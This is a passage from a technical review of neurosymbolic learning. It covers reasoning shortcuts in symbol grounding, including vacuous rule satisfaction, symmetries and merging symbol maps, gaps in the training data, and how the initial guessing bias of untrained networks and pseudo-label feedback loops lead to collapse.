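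Such details could matter because the vacuous solution, *p* = 0 and τ = 1, still makes both loss terms zero. In the simplified formula, training raises τ whenever *p*+*q* is less than 1, the same condition under which semantic loss favours lowering *P*. The remedy keeps some pressure on the network to learn the 6 while τ is changing, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. Whether the network learns the 6 before τ reaches 1 may depend on the learning rates, the strength of the labels and the length of training.

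More training could therefore have made the method work or made no difference. Running it for 60 passes on Takemura and Inoue's data would help show which.

The comparison also used one learning rate and one number of passes for every method, which may have favoured some over others. Such rankings can be sensitive to training settings. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) tried 15 settings for the weight of the rule relative to the labels and found that a poor choice could make a supposedly bad version of implication beat the supposedly best one. The 0% is good evidence that the dual-variable method is fragile, but weaker evidence that the original result was wrong.

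### What the matrix encoding does

Takemura and Inoue developed their encoding from one they had introduced in *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024). It stores each rule as a row of a matrix, with columns for basic statements, such as "the turned picture is a 9", and for their negations. For the missing 6, they add an auxiliary statement *z* that must stay false, and the matrix derives *z* from "*P* and not *Q*". With *z* held false in the input, their formula gives it a derived value of max(0, *p*−*q*), so the loss for breaking the rule is

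$$-\log\bigl(1-\max(0,\,p-q)\bigr).$$

The paper argues that the encoding forces each statement to be almost entirely true or false, so the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. The formula doesn't support this. The loss is zero when *p* and *q* are both 0, which satisfies the rule vacuously even though both values are definite. The loss is also zero when both are 0.1, so the values needn't be definite.

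The gradient is a more plausible explanation. While *p* is larger than *q*, the gradient of this loss is equally large for both probabilities, whereas under semantic loss the gradient for *q* shrinks along with *p*. The formula is standard in fuzzy logic, though, and He and colleagues list it among those with implication bias. Takemura and Inoue compared it with other fuzzy-logic formulas only on addition with labelled sums, where a different one did best. The same comparison on the missing 6 would show whether the formula accounts for the result.

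More broadly, they argue that a method resists shortcuts if each network output corresponds to one logical statement. They acknowledge that NeurASP has this property yet recognised no 6s, so they add that how a method optimises also matters. They credit DeepStochLog's success to "probabilistic exploration" but don't test the idea. The methods also received the rule in different forms. NeurASP got a ban on "turned 9 and not upright 6", while DeepStochLog got a grammar with a step that rewrites a turned 9 as a 6. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how its users wrote the rule.

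### Splitting the satisfaction rate

Li and colleagues reported how often each network obeyed the rule. By that measure alone, semantic loss looks nearly as good as their own method on MNIST and exactly as good on USPS. They also reported how often each part of the rule held, which is enough to calculate how often each combination occurred among the 6s.

| Outcome for pictures of a 6 (%) | Semantic loss, MNIST | Dual variables, MNIST | Semantic loss, USPS | Dual variables, USPS |
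|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned 9 seen, 6 recognised | 0.0 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Turned 9 not seen, 6 recognised | 0.0 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 66.9 |
| Turned 9 not seen, 6 missed | 97.0 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 23.6 |
| Turned 9 seen, 6 missed (rule broken) | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rule obeyed in total | 97.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

On USPS, both methods satisfied the rule 98.8% of the time, although one recognised three-quarters of the 6s and the other recognised none. Even for the successful network, almost a quarter of the USPS score came from pictures on which it missed both the turned 9 and the 6. A satisfaction rate for an if-then rule therefore needs to be split by which part of the rule was true. The share of cases with a false "if" part isn't enough, because a network can miss the turned 9 and still recognise the 6.

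Hardware engineers met the same problem decades ago when they began to check chip designs automatically against formal specifications. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which holds vacuously for any system that never produces a request. The paper cites researchers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem.

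One way to detect a vacuous pass is to replace the "then" part with "false" and run the check again. If the rule still holds, the "then" part made no difference. For the network trained with semantic loss in the 2026 comparison, the altered rule would still hold for 100% of the 6s. A simpler test, which requires no labels, is to count how often the "if" part is true across all the pictures. If the data contain 6s and the network never reads a turned picture as a 9, it is satisfying the rule vacuously.

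## Swapped and merged symbols that the rules cannot tell apart

A network can use every symbol and still assign them to the wrong inputs. Suppose a rule requires two pictures to show different binary digits. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which also obeys the rule. More data of this kind can't correct the mistake, because swapping 0 and 1 never changes whether a pair obeys the rule. Other rules fix the meaning of every symbol, and some fix the meaning of only a few.

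### Renamings that never change the verdict

Jia and colleagues analyse this with symmetries. A renaming σ is a one-to-one map from symbols to symbols, and it is a symmetry of the verifier *V* if

$$V(\sigma(s_1),\dots,\sigma(s_n)) = V(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

for every sequence, valid or not. Applying one symmetry after another gives a third, and undoing a symmetry gives one too, so the symmetries form what mathematicians call a group. The orbit of a symbol is the set of symbols that the symmetries can turn it into. If a symbol is alone in its orbit, every symmetry leaves its name unchanged.

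The rules of Sudoku require only that the digits in each row, column and box differ. All 9! = 362,880 renamings of the digits are therefore symmetries, and the digits form a single orbit. A network trained only on unlabelled solved grids might learn to sort the pictures into nine groups, but it can't learn which group contains the 3s. Digit frequencies don't help either, since each digit appears exactly nine times in every solved grid.

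Unlabelled addition, by contrast, allows only two symbol maps, and only the correct one is one-to-one. The only symmetry is therefore the identity, which leaves every name unchanged, so each of the ten digits is alone in its orbit.

A rule can also allow some swaps but not others. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that exactly one of two pictures shows a 0. Swapping 1 and 2 never changes whether a pair satisfies the rule, but swapping 0 with either of them can. The orbits are {0} and {1, 2}, so any one-to-one renaming that the rule can't detect leaves 0 unchanged.

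### Verification Learning's error bounds

Jia and colleagues bound the error that a rule can cause by adding up the frequencies of all symbols that share an orbit with another symbol. Under the addition rule, no digit does, so the bound is 0%, while in Sudoku all of them do, so it is 100%. In the example with one 0 per pair, half the pictures show a 0 and the other half show a 1 or a 2, which the network might swap, so the bound is 50%.

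They also give a formula for the "average error",

$$\sum_i \frac{P_i}{|O_i|},$$

where *P*ᵢ is the frequency of symbol *i* and |*O*ᵢ| is the size of its orbit. For addition every orbit has size one, so the formula gives 1, which would mean an error of 100% on a task where every symbol is identifiable. For Sudoku it gives 1/9. These values make sense only as accuracies. If the network settles on one of the symmetries at random, a symbol is equally likely to end up as any member of its orbit, and the network reads it correctly with probability 1/|*O*ᵢ|. The formula is therefore the expected accuracy, and the average error is one minus that, or 0 for addition and 8/9 for Sudoku.

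The main theorem bounds the network's error on new data. With high probability, this error is at most the sum of four terms:

- the error on the training data, after choosing the symmetry that makes the predictions match the true symbols best
- a term that grows with the flexibility of the network
- a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows
- the worst-case error caused by the rule.

The first term of the theorem's bound compares the predictions with the true symbols, which the trainer doesn't have, and it can be large even when the verifier accepts every prediction. For the all-zero network on decimal addition, this term is 78.75%, because the network reads only 21.25% of the pictures correctly and the only symmetry available is the identity. The bound holds for this network only because it allows an error of at least 78.75%, so it doesn't show that training on the addition rule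 will find the digits.

The worst-case term doesn't account for this, because it covers only one-to-one renamings. In the example with one 0 per pair, a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and both other digits as 0 still produces exactly one 0 for every pair. It passes every check while misreading every picture, yet the worst-case formula gives an error of 50%. Similarly, a worst-case error of zero for addition rules out swapped digits but not the all-zero map.

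Jia and colleagues' separate assumption about output frequencies excludes every merging map, because a map that sends two symbols to the same one leaves at least one symbol unused. But the rule doesn't enforce this assumption, so a trainer has to meet it some other way.

### Pieces read as queens

Merging can work in one direction only, as in a chess task where a board passes if any piece attacks another. Jia and colleagues point out that a network could read rooks and bishops as queens, since a queen attacks every square that either would attack from the same place. Every attack on the true board therefore remains an attack when the network misreads the pieces this way.

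This map isn't a symmetry. Reading a queen as a rook would fail on boards where the queen attacks diagonally, and reading a rook as a queen can turn an invalid board into a valid one. But the training data contain only valid boards, so the second kind of change never affects the loss. The lack of invalid boards makes no difference for one-to-one renamings. There are finitely many sequences and no two can become the same, so a renaming that keeps every valid sequence valid must also keep every invalid one invalid. A map that merges symbols can keep every valid sequence valid and still make an invalid one valid, so an analysis of symmetries does not cover such maps.

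The attack patterns in Jia and colleagues' code allow more merging than they mention. A queen can make any attack a king can, and a bishop, king or queen can make any attack a pawn can. The queen's pattern covers the attacks of every piece except the knight, so with all six piece types, a network can read every piece except knights as a queen and still pass on every board. If the data include every two-piece board with an attack on it, exactly 32 maps pass. The pawn has four possible readings, the bishop, king and rook have two each, and the queen and knight have one each because no other piece covers their patterns. Of these 32 maps, only the correct one is one-to-one.

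Judging by the published scores, one method seems to have learned these merges. Jia and colleagues added the piece types in alphabetical order and measured accuracy with two to six types. The third column of the table below gives the accuracy a network would have if it merged as many types as the attack patterns allow and all types were equally common. WSABL is a version of abductive learning that weights candidate readings by confidence.

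| Types on the board | Possible merges | Accuracy with those merges, calculated (%) | WSABL (%) | Verification Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, king | None | 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| + knight | None | 100 | 99.80 | 99.90 |
| + pawn | Pawn read as bishop or king | 75 | 75.95 | 98.00 |
| + queen | Bishop, king and pawn read as queen | 40 | 38.30 | 95.70 |
| + rook | Bishop, king, pawn and rook read as queen | 33.3 | 34.35 | 95.15 |

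WSABL's accuracy was nearly perfect until the first possible merge appeared, and then stayed within two percentage points of the calculated values. That match would be a strange coincidence if WSABL were not merging pieces, but this is an inference from accuracy alone, since Jia and colleagues don't report which pieces it confused. Verification Learning, which adjusts its output frequencies, stayed above 95%.

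The attack patterns don't explain every failure. With only bishops and kings, neither piece's pattern covers the other's, yet DeepProbLog scored 49.46%, about what a constant answer would get. Boards with many pieces may be part of the reason. A single attack anywhere satisfies the verifier, so many wrong readings of a crowded board pass by chance.

### Gaps in the data

So far the data have covered everything the rule allows. When some combinations are missing, maps can pass that the full rule would exclude. MNIST-EvenOdd, a test set built to show this, contains pairs of handwritten digits with labelled sums, but only from eight equations:

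| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0+6=6 | 1+5=6 |
| 2+8=10 | 3+7=10 |
| 4+6=10 | 1+9=10 |
| 4+8=12 | 3+9=12 |

The two columns share no digits, so the network can satisfy each column separately. Marconato and colleagues count seven solutions for each column, which gives 7×7 = 49 symbol maps. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) repeats this figure.

The correct number appears to be 36. If the network reads 0 as *t*, the equations for the even digits fix the other readings: 6 becomes 6−*t*, 4 becomes 4+*t*, 8 becomes 8−*t* and 2 becomes 2+*t*. Each reading must be a digit from 0 to 9, so *t* can be any integer from 0 to 5, which gives six solutions. By the same reasoning, the odd digits also have six. Takemura and colleagues found 35 shortcuts for this task with their solver, or 36 maps including the correct one. The count of seven excludes reading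 8 as 3, but the valid solution with *t* = 5 includes that reading.

Any shortcut in one column misreads all five of that column's digits, because each reading is off by the same amount, so 25 of the 36 maps misread every digit. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on these equations ten times with each of three neurosymbolic methods. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions for a class that are correct with the share of its members that the network finds.

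| Method | F1 on sums (%) | F1 on digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

The same small network read both digits of each pair separately. This had eliminated shortcuts when the data covered all 100 pairs, but it made no difference here, because the gaps in the data left wrong maps that a network reading one digit at a time could learn. In their later tutorial, Marconato and colleagues note that the number of surviving maps doesn't depend on the method, so all neurosymbolic architectures share the same ones.

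None of these papers gives the number of maps when the sums are also unlabelled pictures, so that 2+8=10 contains four unlabelled digits. If α(*k*) is the network's reading of digit *k*, then 0+6=06 forces α(0) = 0, and 1+9=10 gives α(9) = 9·α(1), so α(1) is 0 or 1. If α(1) is 0, the remaining equations make every digit 0. If it is 1, α(2) can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and determines the remaining digits. Only five maps therefore satisfy the equations, compared with 36 when the sums are labelled.

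Removing the labels reduces the number of shortcuts here because the pictured sums connect the two columns. For example, 2+8=10 adds even digits but contains the odd digit 1, so the network's readings of the two columns are no longer independent. However, the all-zero map, which labelled sums exclude, now passes. The other three shortcuts also merge digits. With α(2) = 1, for instance, the network reads both 1 and 2 as 1, and 4+8=12 as 2+9=11.

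### Testing one swap at a time

Trying all 3,628,800 renamings of ten digits is slow, and the number grows rapidly with more symbols. Takemura and colleagues look for simpler conditions under which a set of rules allows only the intended map. They call a set of rules discriminative if swapping two symbols in a valid map never produces another valid map. Ten digits allow only 45 swaps of the intended map. If any of these produces a valid map, the rules allow a shortcut, so a set of rules that allows only the intended map must be discriminative.

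The reverse isn't true, as they show with three symbols and the rule that each picture shows the next number in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 satisfies the rule, because the numbers still come in the right order. Swapping any two numbers breaks the rule, because it reverses the cycle. Pictures of weekdays in calendar order would have the same problem, since a network could learn the order of the days perfectly and still be wrong about which one is Monday.

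MNIST-EvenOdd with labelled sums is another counterexample, although Takemura and colleagues don't present it as one. Its only one-to-one shortcut adds 5 to every digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. This turns 4+8=12 into 9+3=12. A test of single swaps would miss this shortcut, because it makes five swaps at once and any one of them alone would break an equation. The mistake would show up in 1+2, which mixes an odd and an even digit, because the network would read it as 6+7.

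In the cycle example, chains of rules connect all the symbols, but shortcuts still exist, so connecting all the symbols isn't enough to exclude them. It isn't necessary either, since some unconnected sets of equations have a unique one-to-one solution. Takemura and colleagues leave open which simple conditions would guarantee that only the intended map passes.

Like Jia and colleagues' bound, most of their theorems cover only one-to-one maps. They argue that this restriction loses nothing when the intended map is the only valid one, because no valid merging maps then exist. This argument works only if the search for valid maps already included merging ones. Their own counts show the problem, because they ran the solver with and without merging maps on tasks from rsbench, the collection introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024).

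One of these tasks is MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and the labelled equations 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the equations identify 0 and 1 but allow several readings of 2, 3 and 4. A network can read these three digits as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The first reading merges 2 with 4, and the second merges 3 with 1. A solver that accepts only one-to-one maps finds neither reading and reports the task as free of shortcuts.

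The table's counts for XOR, MNIST-Half, MNIST-Math and labelled MNIST-EvenOdd come from Takemura and colleagues, and the others follow from the calculations above. XOR is the rule that compares two binary digits, and MNIST-Math is a small system of digit equations.

| Task | All shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
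| MNIST-EvenOdd, labelled sums | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums as pictures | 4 | 0 |
| Addition, sums as pictures, all equations | 1 | 0 |
| Chess, six piece types | 31 | 0 |
| Sudoku, solved grids | 362,879 | 362,879 |

Sudoku is unusual because none of its shortcuts merges symbols. Any merger would put two equal digits in the same row. In five of the eight tasks, every shortcut is a merger, so an analysis that considers only one-to-one maps would find no shortcuts.

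### Symbols of different types

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) raises a separate objection to the theory. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as one renaming that applies to every position, which makes sense when all positions hold digits. In many tasks, though, one position holds a colour and another a shape. CLE4EVR, an rsbench task, shows two objects, each with two possible colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The rule requires the objects to match in colour, shape and material. Leaving size aside, 2×3×2 = 12 combinations satisfy it.

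Xu measures how many of these alternatives the symmetries account for by calculating the share of unexplained pairs, which are pairs of valid combinations that no symmetry turns into each other. Applying a single renaming to all positions requires putting colours, shapes and materials on one scale, for example by numbering each attribute's values 0, 1, 2 in the order of the configuration file. With that numbering, only one renaming besides the identity preserves the rule. It swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and two of the three shapes, all at once. This links the 12 valid combinations in six of the 66 possible pairs, so the other 60, or 90.91%, are unexplained.

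This result depends on the numbering. When Xu changed the order in which the file listed the shapes, a different shape stayed fixed, although the rule treats all three alike. Xu's correction allows a separate renaming of the values at each position. The two objects still have to match, so the same renaming of colours, shapes and materials must apply to both, which leaves 2×6×2 = 24 symmetries. These connect all 12 combinations, and the share of unexplained pairs falls to 0%.

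Xu acknowledges that the correction doesn't overturn Takemura and colleagues' shortcut counts. They had to encode the different types to run their solver, but their paper doesn't say how. The objection is that the definition gives different answers for different encodings. Even after the correction, one must still choose whether to include the two size positions and whether the renaming of sizes has to be the same for both objects. If the positions are included and the renaming is shared, 44.86% of pairs are unexplained, because no shared renaming can make two equal sizes unequal. With a separate renaming for each object, the figure is 0% again. Xu connects this choice to the design of the network, since a single network that reads both objects can make only shared renamings, while separate networks can make different ones.

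For larger rules, symmetries explain very little under any definition, and a rule with almost no symmetries can still allow a huge number of wrong readings. In BDD-OIA, a driving task, 20 yes-or-no observations about a scene determine which of four actions are allowed. Xu found that 812,250 of the roughly one million combinations of observations lead only to "stop". The only symmetry besides the identity flips one observation that has no effect on the result, which leaves 99.9999% of pairs unexplained. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light still gets "stop" right, but no symmetry turns one of these observations into the other.

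### Errors in trained models

Xu also trained models on sums and products of two handwritten digits, with ten random starting points per task, to see which of the possible shortcuts they would learn. The models had labels for the result but not for the digits. In this experiment, a shortcut is a single example on which the network misreads at least one digit and still gets the result right, rather than a whole symbol map.

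The models made 94 such errors, all on examples whose product was 0. None occurred on the 48 other results that more than one pair of digits can produce, even though these made up 34,800 of the 40,000 evaluations. Multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the other digit is, so a network that reads 0×7 as 0×1 still gets the right product. Xu then redefined multiplication so that 7 behaved as 0 normally does, and all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

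Symmetries aren't needed to predict that shortcuts concentrate at 0. For any nonzero product, and for every sum, misreading just one digit changes the result, so a shortcut requires two errors that cancel out, which is rare when a network reads most digits correctly. Xu tested this explanation by simulating independent errors at each model's own error rates, and the simulated shortcuts also concentrated at 0. The trained models made 9.4 shortcuts per starting point, compared with 6.2 in the simulation, and made more than the simulation in all ten cases. The rule therefore determined where the shortcuts occurred, but something about training made them about 50% more common than in the simulation.

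In a second experiment, on CLE4EVR, twenty models produced 20,223 errors that left the label unchanged. In every case a symmetry connected the wrong reading to the true one, but this was guaranteed because the symmetries on this task connect all valid readings. The experiment does show that the numbering by file order would have reported between 78% and 88% of these errors as unexplained.

Neither experiment shows whether a network trained without any labels would swap symbols or merge them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) offers some evidence from a task where both are possible and the only label is whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The paper reports that trained models tended to merge digits, and suggests that they may be biased towards simple solutions.

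Merging alone is weak evidence for such a preference. A map passes this task if it keeps or reverses the parity of every digit, so there are 2×5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, passing maps. Only 2×(5!)² = 28,800 of them are one-to-one. If a network learned a passing map at random, it would merge digits more than 99.8% of the time. Extreme merging would be much stronger evidence, since only 50 passing maps reduce the ten digits to two.

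## How the bias of an untrained network leads to collapse

Counting the symbol maps that pass a rule doesn't predict which one a network will learn. Only two maps pass the addition rule, the correct map and the all-zero map, yet DeepProbLog's published scores match the all-zero map in every number base. The network's state before training may partly explain this. An untrained network rarely spreads its guesses evenly over the classes, and it may give almost every input the same class.

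### Initial guessing bias

*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2024) named this tendency and explained where it comes from. A classifier has one output node per class and picks the class whose node has the largest value. Suppose a classifier with two classes processes a whole data set before training, when its weights are still random. The weights leading to the two nodes differ, so the nodes' average values over the data set normally differ too. If the gap between the averages is small compared with the variation from input to input, the network picks each class about half the time, but if the gap is large, it picks the class whose node has the higher average for almost every input, whatever the input shows.

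The paper measures the bias by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of a node's average across random sets of weights}}{\text{variance of a node's output across inputs}}.$$

In very wide networks, both quantities follow normal distributions. The share of inputs that a network assigns to the first class is then Φ(√γ·*Z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *Z* is a standard normal number drawn once for each network. When γ is 0, every network splits the data evenly. When γ is 1, all splits are equally likely, and when γ is above 1, lopsided splits are the most common. The favoured class depends on the random weights, so a new set may favour the other one.

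The offset comes from the hidden layers. For a network with one hidden layer, Francazi and colleagues prove that the bias appears if and only if the hidden nodes have a non-zero average over the data.

ReLU, the most widely used activation function, replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is positive. Each output node multiplies these positive averages by its own random weights and adds them up, which gives it a constant offset. Tanh is symmetric for positive and negative values, so when the data is centred on zero, its average output is zero and no offset arises.

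Depth strengthens the bias but can't create it. The table gives values for wide ReLU networks with two classes and random inputs centred on zero. They follow from the correlation *c* between a node's outputs for two unrelated inputs, because γ = *c*/(1−*c*). One hidden layer gives *c* = 1/π, and each further layer raises *c*.

| Hidden layers | γ | Networks that give over 90% of inputs to one class (%) |
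|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 19 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 44 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 62 |

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, can create the bias and strengthen it. With ReLU and max pooling, a single hidden layer was enough to make near-total preference for one class the most likely outcome. Data that is not centred on zero, such as pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, has a similar effect.

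Francazi and colleagues also tested untrained convolutional networks on photographs of cats and dogs. Networks with tanh and average pooling most often split the pictures evenly, while networks with ReLU and max pooling most often put them all in one class. The bias also appeared when a pre-trained network was given a new, untrained final part, and it grew with the depth of that part.

Untrained language models are also biased toward particular tokens, though the size of the bias varies greatly. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random sequences to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for up to 10.2% of the sequences. A small LLaMA-2 model never predicted the same token for more than 0.09% of them.

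### Design choices that reduce the bias

The same theory suggests reducing the bias by centring the data on zero, using an antisymmetric activation such as tanh, or shifting ReLU by a constant so that its average output is zero. Smaller pooling windows and fewer layers also help when some bias is present.

*Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2026) studies normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. Batch normalisation computes its averages for each node over many inputs, while layer normalisation computes them for each input over many nodes. The paper proves that, in ReLU networks, the position of these layers matters before training begins.

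| Position | Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| After ReLU | Nearly even guesses | Nearly even guesses |
| Before ReLU | Mild bias that doesn't grow with depth | Bias that grows with depth |

Batch normalisation before ReLU removes the offset inherited from earlier layers, but the ReLU then creates a new one. With batch normalisation, the bias therefore stays near the level of a single hidden layer. Layer normalisation in the same position does not remove the offsets of individual nodes, so they build up across layers.

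In an experiment with the image network ResNet-9, moving batch normalisation from its usual place before the activation to after it made early training faster and more even across classes. The theory assumes random inputs, but its predictions closely matched the guesses of untrained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They fitted MNIST less well because its pictures have many pixels in common, which strengthens the bias. Since most of the addition experiments use MNIST digits, their networks may start out more biased than the table suggests.

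### How true labels correct the bias

When all classes are equally common, a biased network can't be accurate until it loses its bias. If it puts 90% of all pictures in one of ten such classes, its accuracy is at most 20%. In the 2024 experiments on training with labels, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it, and their accuracy improved only as they lost it.

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, compared how three loss functions deal with the bias. They used ResNet-50, a much deeper image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Before training, the network gave one class an average probability of nearly one and the other nine nearly zero.

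All three losses used the true labels. Cross-entropy has its largest gradients when the labelled class has a low probability, so it strongly corrects a network that favours the wrong class. Blurry loss gives such examples less weight, and piecewise-zero loss ignores any example whose labelled class has a probability of 0.1 or less. Both aim to protect training from wrong labels, on the assumption that a label with a very low predicted probability is probably wrong.

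During the first pass over the data, the average probabilities moved to about 0.1 under every loss. Cross-entropy then raised the probabilities of the correct classes together, and blurry loss did the same more slowly. Under piecewise-zero loss, the probability of the class that the network had favoured at the start rose again while the others fell. The network classified that class perfectly and the rest poorly, despite training on true labels, because the loss ignored classes to which the network assigned low probabilities.

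The initial fall under piecewise-zero loss is puzzling, because at first the examples from the nine other classes should have had almost no influence. Batch normalisation may be responsible. During evaluation it normally uses running averages from training, and before training these still have their default values. Some of the extreme initial preference could therefore come from the evaluation settings and vanish after a few updates. The later rebound doesn't depend on this explanation, but the experiment covers only one architecture and one data set.

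Networks can also ignore their inputs early in training even if they don't favor any answer at the start. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found that networks first learn the best single answer to give for every input, which is the average of the labels when training uses squared error. They proved this for linear networks with learnable constants and observed the same phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

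With labels, this phase ends because even the best constant answer has a substantial loss. For ten equally common digits, its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 per picture, and the network can reduce that only by using the pictures. On unlabelled addition, answering zero for every picture gives zero loss, so a network that reaches this answer gets no training signal to change. This comparison is an inference, because Rubruck and colleagues didn't train with a verifier.

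### A worked example with binary addition

None of these papers works through the following example, which shows how the early phase can end in collapse. Binary addition has four valid equations: 0+0=00, 0+1=01, 1+0=01 and 1+1=10. Suppose an input-independent network gives the digit 1 a probability of *q* for every picture. A sequence drawn from its outputs passes the check with probability

$$P(q) = (1-q)^4 + 2q^2(1-q)^2 + q^3(1-q).$$

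The first term is the probability of 0+0=00, the second is the combined probability of 0+1=01 and 1+0=01, and the third is the probability of 1+1=10. As *q* falls from 1 to 0, *P* increases throughout from 0 to 1, and is 0.25 at *q* = 0.5. Semantic loss is −log *P*, so gradient descent lowers *q* from any starting point between 0 and 1, and the network approaches the all-zero solution.

Even a network with no preference between 0 and 1 (*q* = 0.5) moves towards 0. It produces eight 1s for every 16 digits on average, while the four valid equations contain seven 1s among their 16 digits. Training reduces this excess of 1s, which makes 0+0=00 the most probable valid reading and strengthens the push towards 0.

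A real network can escape by starting to use the pictures, so it matters whether training on this loss leads it to do so. As long as the network treats every picture alike, the loss pushes its output for a picture in a direction and by an amount that depend only on the picture's position. At *q* = 0.5, the loss pushes only the output for the third picture, the carry, and it pushes it toward 0 because three of the four valid equations have a 0 there. Since most carries are 0s, pictures of 0 receive more of this push than pictures of 1. This difference is the only information about the digits in the first update.

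The next table shows the average push on the network's score for the digit 1, assuming the four equations are equally common. Positive numbers mean a push towards reading the picture as 0.

| *q* | Probability of passing | Push on pictures of 0 | Push on pictures of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.184 | 0.212 |
| 0.7 | 0.199 | 0.101 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.145 | 0.116 |
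| 0.1 | 0.673 | 0.088 | 0.085 |

Training pushes both kinds of picture towards 0, so the network can learn to separate them only through the difference between the two columns. That difference is 0.048 at *q* = 0.5 but only 0.003 at *q* = 0.1. At *q* = 0.9 it has the wrong sign, so the first updates push the 1s towards 0 harder than they push the 0s. A strong bias in either direction therefore weakens or reverses the difference the network needs to learn from.

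### Selecting one equation makes the starting point decisive

Verification Learning trains on the best-scoring valid sequence instead of all valid sequences. It first changes the probabilities through distribution alignment, which is left out here. If *q* is below one half, the best-scoring valid sequence is 0+0=00 for every example, so the network trains only on 0s and collapses immediately.

If *q* is above one half, the best-scoring valid sequence is always 1+1=10. Three of its four digits are 1s, so an input-independent network minimizes its cross-entropy on these targets at *q* = 0.75, where the loss is 0.56 nats per picture.

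A network that uses the pictures but doesn't know their positions can lower the loss only from 0.562 to 0.560. To do so, it would give the digit 1 a probability of 7/9 for pictures of 0 and 5/7 for pictures of 1, which is the wrong way round. The best-scoring valid sequence would still be 1+1=10 for every example, so the network stays stuck reading every picture as 1, although that reading never passes the check.

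Both failures require the network to rank the valid equations in the same order for every example. If its outputs vary enough between pictures, different examples receive different pseudo-labels, and some of these can be correct. The ratio γ matters because a small γ means that the variation between inputs is large compared with the network's fixed preference.

In base 10, 0 is the only digit that passes the check when it fills every position, and about one in ten untrained networks would favour it by chance. Initial bias towards 0 therefore can't by itself explain why DeepProbLog collapsed in every base. The rule also pushes networks towards 0, because zeros make up 21% of the digits in the valid decimal equations. Semantic loss starts raising the probability of 0 even in a network that gives all ten digits the same probability.

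### The self-confirming loop

Pseudo-labels create a feedback loop. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems*, point out that fitting the network to a chosen reading makes that reading more probable, so it tends to be chosen again. They conclude that earlier methods depended heavily on a good initial network. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns of a "vicious cycle" in which a wrongly chosen reading becomes a training target and later rounds reinforce it.

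In the binary example, the score of 0+0=00 relative to the other valid equations rises quickly as *q* falls. It is 2.25 times the score of the next best valid equation at *q* = 0.4, 5.4 times at *q* = 0.3, and 81 times at *q* = 0.1.

Li, Yao and their co-authors use a temperature to delay the choice between valid readings. At a high temperature, training gives all valid readings similar weight. As the temperature falls, the more probable readings gain weight, until only the most probable one counts. They tested this on handwritten formulas of seven symbols, labelled with their results but not their symbols. A version that kept the temperature close to zero throughout classified 55.1% of the symbols correctly, and a sampled version of semantic loss classified 70.5% correctly. The best version with gradual cooling and a final stage at zero temperature reached 98.6%.

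This result supports the view that early commitment is harmful, but the labelled results rule out the all-zero solution. On unlabelled binary addition, a high temperature would lead a network that ignores its input to *q* = 7/16, the share of 1s in the valid equations. Because this is below one half, cooling would then select 0+0=00 unless the network had learned to tell the digits apart by then.

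### When training can no longer change the labels

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, explain mathematically how the loop entrenches errors. They consider pictures with two possible labels and a network in which only the last layer learns. Their training method amounts to gradient descent on semantic loss. An "explanation" is a complete assignment of labels to the training pictures that satisfies every constraint. The "legal evidence" is the probability that the network's labels satisfy all the constraints together.

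An explanation attracts nearby states of the network if it differs from every other explanation in at least two labels. Changing only one of its labels breaks a constraint, so the method discards that alternative and restores the original label, whether or not that label is correct.

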